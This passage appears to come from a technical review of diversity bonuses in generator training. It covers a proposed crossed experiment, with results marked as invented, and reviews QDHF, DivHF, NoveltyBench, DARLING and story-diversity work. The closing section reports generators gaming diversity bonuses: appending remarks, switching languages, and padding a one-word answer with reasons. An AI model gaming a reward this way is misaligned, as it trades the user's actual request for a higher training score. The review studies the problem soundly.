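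The sets should not depend on the encoders under test. Su and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to choose Wikipedia subjects that lie far apart in its embedding, and later tested the same encoder on sentences about those subjects. The subjects also have labels from Wikipedia, so the test isn't wholly circular, but choosing them this way may have made the test easier for that encoder.

### A crossed test for circularity

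Comparing a diversity bonus computed in the reward model's embedding with one from a general-purpose encoder would be informative, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of using the same model for both quality and diversity. The general-purpose encoder might be better at measuring difference, whichever model scored quality.

A crossed experiment can separate these effects. It needs two reward models with different pretraining and different preference data. Researchers would train the same generator with each reward model's score, once with the diversity bonus computed in the first model's embedding and once with it computed in the second's. The score and the bonus would use the same embedding in two of the four combinations. Runs without a bonus would provide a baseline for each score.

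The table gives invented results for human-rated variety on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Bonus in embedding 1 | Bonus in embedding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score from reward model 1 | 3.0 (shared) | 3.6 |
| Score from reward model 2 | 3.4 | 3.2 (shared) |

Embedding 2 is the better measure overall, averaging 3.4 against 3.2 for embedding 1. Someone who tested only the first reward model would see a gain of 0.6 from switching to embedding 2 and might attribute all of it to independence. But the two separate combinations average 3.5 and the two shared ones 3.1, so sharing causes a loss of 0.4. The remaining 0.2 of the gain comes from the better embedding.

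For a fair comparison, all four combinations should use the same distance formula, layer and pooling rule, give bonuses with the same spread, and calculate advantages in a way that doesn't cancel the bonus. Each needs several training runs and several bonus weights, so that the researchers can compare generators of equal quality. The evaluation should use the same number of outputs for each generator, because the Vendi score tends to grow with sample size. Farnia and colleagues found it still rising at 20,000 images.

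People should judge quality as well as variety, because an independent encoder can reward a fault that the reward model doesn't detect, such as the invented statistic in essay E. The reward model's score wouldn't fall, and the fault would count as useful variety.

The researchers should also measure diversity with the two training embeddings and at least one held-out encoder that shares no pretraining with either reward model. They should first confirm through calibration that the held-out encoder responds to the relevant differences. A large gain in diversity under the embedding used for the bonus wouldn't by itself indicate circularity, since training on any measure tends to raise that measure most.

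The sign of circularity would be a particular combination of results. At equal quality, the shared combinations would increase distance in their own embeddings, but they would gain less than the separate combinations in both human ratings and the held-out encoder. Other results would point to other causes:

| Human-rated variety at equal quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Lower when score and bonus share an embedding, for both reward models | Sharing causes a loss |
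| Higher with one embedding, whichever model scores quality | That embedding measures difference better |
| No gain with either embedding, although measured distances rise | Both miss the relevant differences, or the generator exploits both |
| Similar gains in all four combinations | Sharing is harmless on this task |

The second result would still be a reason to change encoders, but the improvement wouldn't depend on keeping the bonus separate from the score.

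To link a loss to blind spots, the researchers could also collect, before training, pairs of good outputs that people call different but that lie close together in one reward model's embedding. After training, they could check how often each generator still produces both kinds of output. If these differences disappear mainly when that reward model supplies both the score and the bonus, the shared blind spot is the likely cause. If they disappear just as often when the other model supplies the score, the problem is the bonus encoder itself, not the use of one model for both roles.

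## What do human judgments of difference add?

People's judgments of which outputs are alike provide information about differences that don't affect quality, most of which preference comparisons leave out. These judgments can also correct an embedding that records a difference but places the outputs too close together. They can't restore a difference the embedding has lost, so a measure learned from the reward model's embedding will miss that difference, while one learned from the outputs themselves could capture it. The main experiments used simulated answers or a model trained on human labels, and none asked people for judgments during training.

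### Which is better, and which is more alike

Essays A, B and C on the carbon tax are equally good, but B makes a different argument from A, while C makes the same argument as A in a bulleted list. Quality comparisons teach a reward model only to score the three equally. If people instead choose whether B or C is more like A, most would probably pick C, so A should be closer to C than to B in the embedding.

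Preferences can also split evenly either because readers are indifferent or because they strongly disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the example of a sentence that could use either of two synonyms. A reader with no strong preference would pick each version about half the time. With a sonnet and a free-verse poem, half of readers may strongly prefer one and half the other. The preference data look the same in both cases, but readers would call the two sentences nearly identical and the two poems different.

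A common way to learn from such answers is the triplet loss. For a reference output 1, an output 2 that people find more like it, and an output 3 that they find less like it, the loss is

max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where z is the learned embedding, D is a distance and m is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once output 3 is at least m further from the reference than output 2. Suppose an embedding places C at a distance of 1 from A, and B at a distance of 0.3. With m = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 + 1 − 0.3 = 1.2, and training can lower it by shrinking differences in format and stretching differences in argument.

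In the shared embedding of the earlier example, A and B coincide, so no adjustment can bring the loss below 0.5. If the loss for many triplets stays at or above the margin, that suggests the embedding lacks the information people used, although conflicting answers can have the same effect.

### Quality Diversity through Human Feedback

Two groups posted methods for learning from similarity judgments within eight days of each other in October 2023. Both methods use MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that divides the space of descriptors into cells and keeps the best solution found in each. The one called QDHF comes from Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*. It works as follows:

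1. A fixed feature extractor turns each solution into a vector.
2. A linear projection reduces the vector to two numbers, which serve as the descriptor.
3. An evaluator sees three solutions and chooses which of two is more like the first.
4. The triplet loss adjusts the projection to fit the answers.
5. MAP-Elites divides the two-dimensional space into a grid and makes random changes to stored solutions. It keeps a new solution if its cell is empty or holds a worse one.
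6. The evaluator answers questions about the solutions found so far, and the method updates the projection and rebuilds the archive.

The updates take place at the start and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the run. The first solutions are random and mostly poor, so a projection fitted only to them may miss the differences among good ones. To test this, Ding and colleagues also ran a version that collects all its answers at the start.

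The experiments used two robot tasks in which the true descriptor is known. For the arm, it is the position of the end point, and for the maze, it is the robot's final position. The "human" answers were simulated from those positions, with 1,000 answers for the arm and 200 for the maze. The table shows the total quality across a grid of true positions, first for every solution found during the search and then for the final archive. AURORA learns a descriptor without human judgments, and each column gives the best result among its four versions.

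| Descriptor | Arm, all found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| All answers at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

QDHF found almost as much as a search that used the true positions, but its final archive kept less of what it found. In the maze, that archive was no better than the archives built with the other learned descriptors.

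Both tasks were easy for the projection, because a linear function of the features can reproduce the true position exactly. The arm's features are sines and cosines of its accumulated joint angles, and its end point is a weighted sum of these. The maze features include the robot's position at every step, so the projection only has to select the last position. Similarity judgments can evidently be used to find the relevant difference when the features contain it, but the experiments don't test features that have lost that information.

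Ding and colleagues also varied the number of answers in the arm task. The final score closely followed the projection's accuracy in predicting held-out answers, and the researchers suggest checking that accuracy to decide whether to collect more answers. Wrong answers harmed the archive more than the search. When a fifth of the answers were flipped at random, the score for all solutions fell from 72.5 to 62.6, and the archive's score fell from 56.4 to 35.4.

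### Images judged by DreamSim

For images, Ding and colleagues searched for varied inputs to Stable Diffusion without retraining it. They used DreamSim instead of people to make 10,000 similarity judgments. DreamSim was trained on NIGHTS, a collection of about 20,000 image triplets with human judgments. The paper does not report how often DreamSim agrees with people.

CLIP scored how well each image matched its prompt and also supplied the 512 features that the projection reduced to two. The paper doesn't specify whether the score and the features came from the same version of CLIP. If they did, quality and difference came from one embedding, and DreamSim's answers changed only how the method measured distance in it. The projection could then emphasise differences that barely affect the CLIP score, but it couldn't recover any that CLIP discards.

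The baseline generated images at random and kept those with the best CLIP scores. Over 100 simple prompts, QDHF raised the mean DreamSim distance from 0.405 to 0.517, while the CLIP score rose slightly from 67.6 to 68.5. The user study is better evidence because DreamSim had also guided the search. Users found QDHF's images more diverse in 66.7% of cases and the baseline's in 24.8%, and they preferred QDHF's images by 58.4% to 31.9%.

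This still doesn't isolate the value of the similarity judgments, because the image experiments didn't include the same search with an unsupervised projection of CLIP's features. In the paper's example grids, QDHF's images are also sampled evenly from the archive, whereas the baseline's are those with the highest CLIP scores, and selecting by score may favour near-copies.

Two prompts show where the approach can fail. For "an image of urban downtown", QDHF's images varied little except between day and night, and Ding and colleagues suspect that DreamSim doesn't generalise well to cityscapes. For an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most users found QDHF's images more diverse, but more than half preferred the less diverse set.

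### Diversity from Human Feedback

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes DivHF, the other method from October 2023. An evaluator sees three solutions and chooses the two that are most alike and the two that are most different. These choices rank all three pairs, so each question has six possible responses, compared with two in QDHF.

The most similar pair and the most different pair always have one solution in common. Calling it solution 1, DivHF sets the probability that people find it more like solution 2 than solution 3 at

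σ(λ(s₁₂ − s₁₃)),

where s is the cosine similarity of the learned descriptors and λ controls how sharply the probability responds. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with similarities in place of rewards.

Wang, Xue and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated walking robots. The true descriptor was the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and a program used it to answer 25,000 questions without error. People would need more than 200 hours to answer that many at half a minute each. The researchers also trained the same network with QDHF's loss, so the table compares the two losses, not the complete methods. Accuracy is the share of held-out triplets for which the network ranked all three pairs correctly. The score, in thousands, combines quality and variety.

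| Robot | Accuracy, QDHF loss | Accuracy, DivHF | Score, QDHF loss | Score, DivHF | Score, true descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 36% | 56% | 784 | 853 | 2,550 |
| Walker2D | 56% | 66% | 372 | 354 | 700 |
| Ant | 61% | 72% | 266 | 279 | 797 |
| Humanoid | 31% | 31% | 212 | 350 | 725 |

Random guessing would get 17% right. DivHF's loss was at least as accurate on every robot, and more accurate methods tended to rank higher on the final score. But the relationship was much weaker than in QDHF's arm task. On Walker2D the more accurate descriptor gave the lower score, and on Humanoid two equally accurate ones gave very different scores. The best learned result on HalfCheetah, 1,368, came from a simpler version of DivHF that was only 35% accurate. It is therefore reasonable to check accuracy on held-out judgments before training, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee more variety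 afterwards.

Most later methods train a judge of difference once, on existing human labels, and then use it throughout training. DiverseGRPO and DRIFT do this for images with DreamSim. For text, the labels come mainly from NoveltyBench.

### Learned judges for text

In *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) define two responses as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs by this rule and used 1,000 to train a classifier. On the other 100, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to an appendix. It outperformed BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, three standard measures of text similarity.

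The benchmark counts the distinct answers among ten responses by comparing each new response with one member of every existing group and starting a new group if the classifier finds no match. If the classifier were wrong in a random 20% of comparisons, ten equivalent responses would count as about 2.0 distinct answers instead of 1, and ten different ones as about 5.5 instead of 10. The highest average in the benchmark is 6.74, so the real errors must follow some other pattern, but they can still make the count understate the difference between a varied model and a repetitive one.

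DARLING uses this kind of judge in training. Li and colleagues used the same human labels to train a new classifier that accepts much longer responses, and it matched human judgments on 78% of held-out pairs. Because the classifier takes both responses as input together, it doesn't depend on whether a single vector for each response preserves the difference, but it needs 28 comparisons for a group of eight responses.

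The gain from the judge is easiest to see in runs that use the same version of GRPO. DARLING doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, and removing that division alone raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49 out of ten in runs with the bonus. The table compares three runs without the division, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had 5.28 distinct answers and a win rate of 31.9% before training.

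| Diversity bonus | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Four-word sequences found in no other response | 53.8% | 3.59 |
| Learned judge | 55.2% | 5.49 |

The learned judge preserved far more variety than counting phrases did, at similar quality. However, the counts in the last column come from NoveltyBench's classifier, which learned from the same human labels as the judge. If those labels contain a systematic mistake, both classifiers could share it. Li and colleagues also didn't test a bonus from a general-purpose encoder, so the comparison doesn't show how much the human labels add beyond an ordinary embedding.

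The DARLING paper measured success in mathematics by correct answers, which requires no judgment of how different the answers are. Across four competitions, DARLING's average single-attempt accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than GRPO's for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points higher for a 14-billion-parameter model. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts was 7.6 and 10.2 points higher, respectively.

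This is stronger evidence that a learned judge can help, but it isn't evidence about human judgments, because Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled the pairs of solutions used to train the mathematical classifier. The classifier's 89% accuracy measures its agreement with Llama.

### Naming the difference

People can only judge difference consistently if they know which difference to look for. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), using sets of generated images whose contents they controlled. One set might show roses in eight colours, while another might show eight kinds of flower, all red. The first set is more diverse in colour. The table shows how often raters gave the intended answer.

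| Instructions | Sets of four images | Sets of eight images |
|---|---|---|
| Compare diversity, no attribute named | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Compare diversity of a named attribute | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Count the values of the attribute first, then compare | not given here | 77.9% |

The low figures in the first row don't mean that raters judged badly, since someone who sees eight kinds of red flower can reasonably call the set diverse. Even when the attribute was named, raters couldn't see some of the intended differences. In a set of chairs made from eight materials, all the raters counted only three or four, because materials such as iron and aluminium looked alike.

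In the main study, 20 raters used the counting version to compare five image generators on 86 object-attribute pairs, such as the colour of an apple. The raters agreed closely, with Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) above 0.8 in every comparison of two generators.

Albuquerque and colleagues then checked whether the Vendi score, computed with different encoders, was higher for the set the raters picked. Excluding ties, the score and the raters agreed about 65% of the time, with no significant difference between encoders. Agreement rose to about 80% for the quarter of comparisons in which the raters' counts differed by more than four. The encoders that use only the image (Inception, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels) did best on those comparisons.

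However, the best encoder depended on the test. Inception matched raters' judgments well on the generators' images, where low diversity usually meant near-copies. It did poorly on the controlled sets, where one attribute changed while another stayed fixed, and the vision transformer did best. A diversity bonus has to work in both situations, since training can produce near-copies and can also vary the wrong attribute.

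Encoders that accept text along with the image let a developer name the attribute, but the text made little difference. Asking about the attribute gave no consistent advantage over asking the unrelated question of where the Eiffel Tower is. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that received both sets of images and an instruction to count the attribute's values, did better than the human raters on the controlled sets.

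If the question doesn't specify which attribute to compare, disagreement between evaluators can also remove the training signal. Suppose half the evaluators judge essays by argument and find C more like A, while the other half judge by format and find B more like A. The average triplet loss is then m whenever the distances from A to B and from A to C differ by no more than m, including when both distances are zero. Training on these answers therefore doesn't push the projection to preserve differences in either argument or format. Wang, Xue and colleagues list such differences between people as a problem for future work.

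### Quality in diversity ratings

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* trains a story writer, DivLM, with a bonus for spreading stories evenly over genres, styles and tones and for using different names. A language model assigns each story's categories. Its labels matched human labels 89.9% of the time, almost as often as people matched one another (91.6%). But people can agree on the categories of a single story more easily than on the diversity of a whole set, and ratings of difference can also depend on quality.

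Three people rated the diversity of each set of five stories from 1 to 5. The table compares their average ratings with two automatic measures for DivLM, DQO and DDPO (a version of DPO that promotes diversity). The automatic figures come from a larger test with ten stories per prompt.

| Method | Human quality rating | Human diversity rating | Category and name bonus | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
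| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.380 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.638 | 0.236 |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.705 | 0.226 |

DDPO had the largest cosine distance, but people rated its stories only slightly more diverse than DQO's. Fewer than 2% of DDPO's stories were complete. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* suggests that people may hesitate to call a set diverse when its stories are poor. The data fit that explanation, but people may also have noticed that DDPO's stories differed in ways that didn't matter. Asking people to rate sets of equal quality would help separate the two explanations.

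If poor quality lowers diversity ratings, a judge trained on those ratings will partly measure quality. The diversity bonus would then overlap with the quality score again, even if two unrelated networks computed them. This overlap could be useful for essay D, the badly written copy of A, because D would earn a smaller bonus for being different. NoveltyBench's definition has a similar effect by design, because a user who has read A gains nothing from D. But a judge trained on diversity ratings might also undervalue a clumsy essay with a new argument, which training could otherwise have improved. Counting the arguments in a set, as Albuquerque and colleagues' raters counted colours, would probably keep diversity more separate from quality than a general rating does.

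### Training against a learned judge

A generator can learn to exploit a trained judge of difference, as happened with Lee and colleagues' judge of mathematical strategy. The failure of DARLING's phrase-counting bonus was easier to see. On math problems, the model added remarks about the problem's difficulty after the final answer or switched languages, and its single-attempt accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO.

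Some of DARLING's examples suggest a milder form of the same problem. One prompt asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says that no explanation is necessary. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with several sentences of reasons. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but a shopper who wanted only a name would learn nothing from the second. Asked to pick a number, the trained model chose 53 in two of four attempts, with a different explanation each time. These few examples don't show how often this happens, and the trained model did name more distinct shops and numbers than before.

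Collecting new judgments on the generator's latest outputs could correct such errors. QDHF's arm experiment gives some support, since spreading the same 1,000 answers over the run raised the score for all solutions from 54.5 to 72.5. Those answers were simulated, though, and the solutions were joint angles, which can mislead a judge in far fewer ways than text can. DARLING kept its classifier fixed throughout training.
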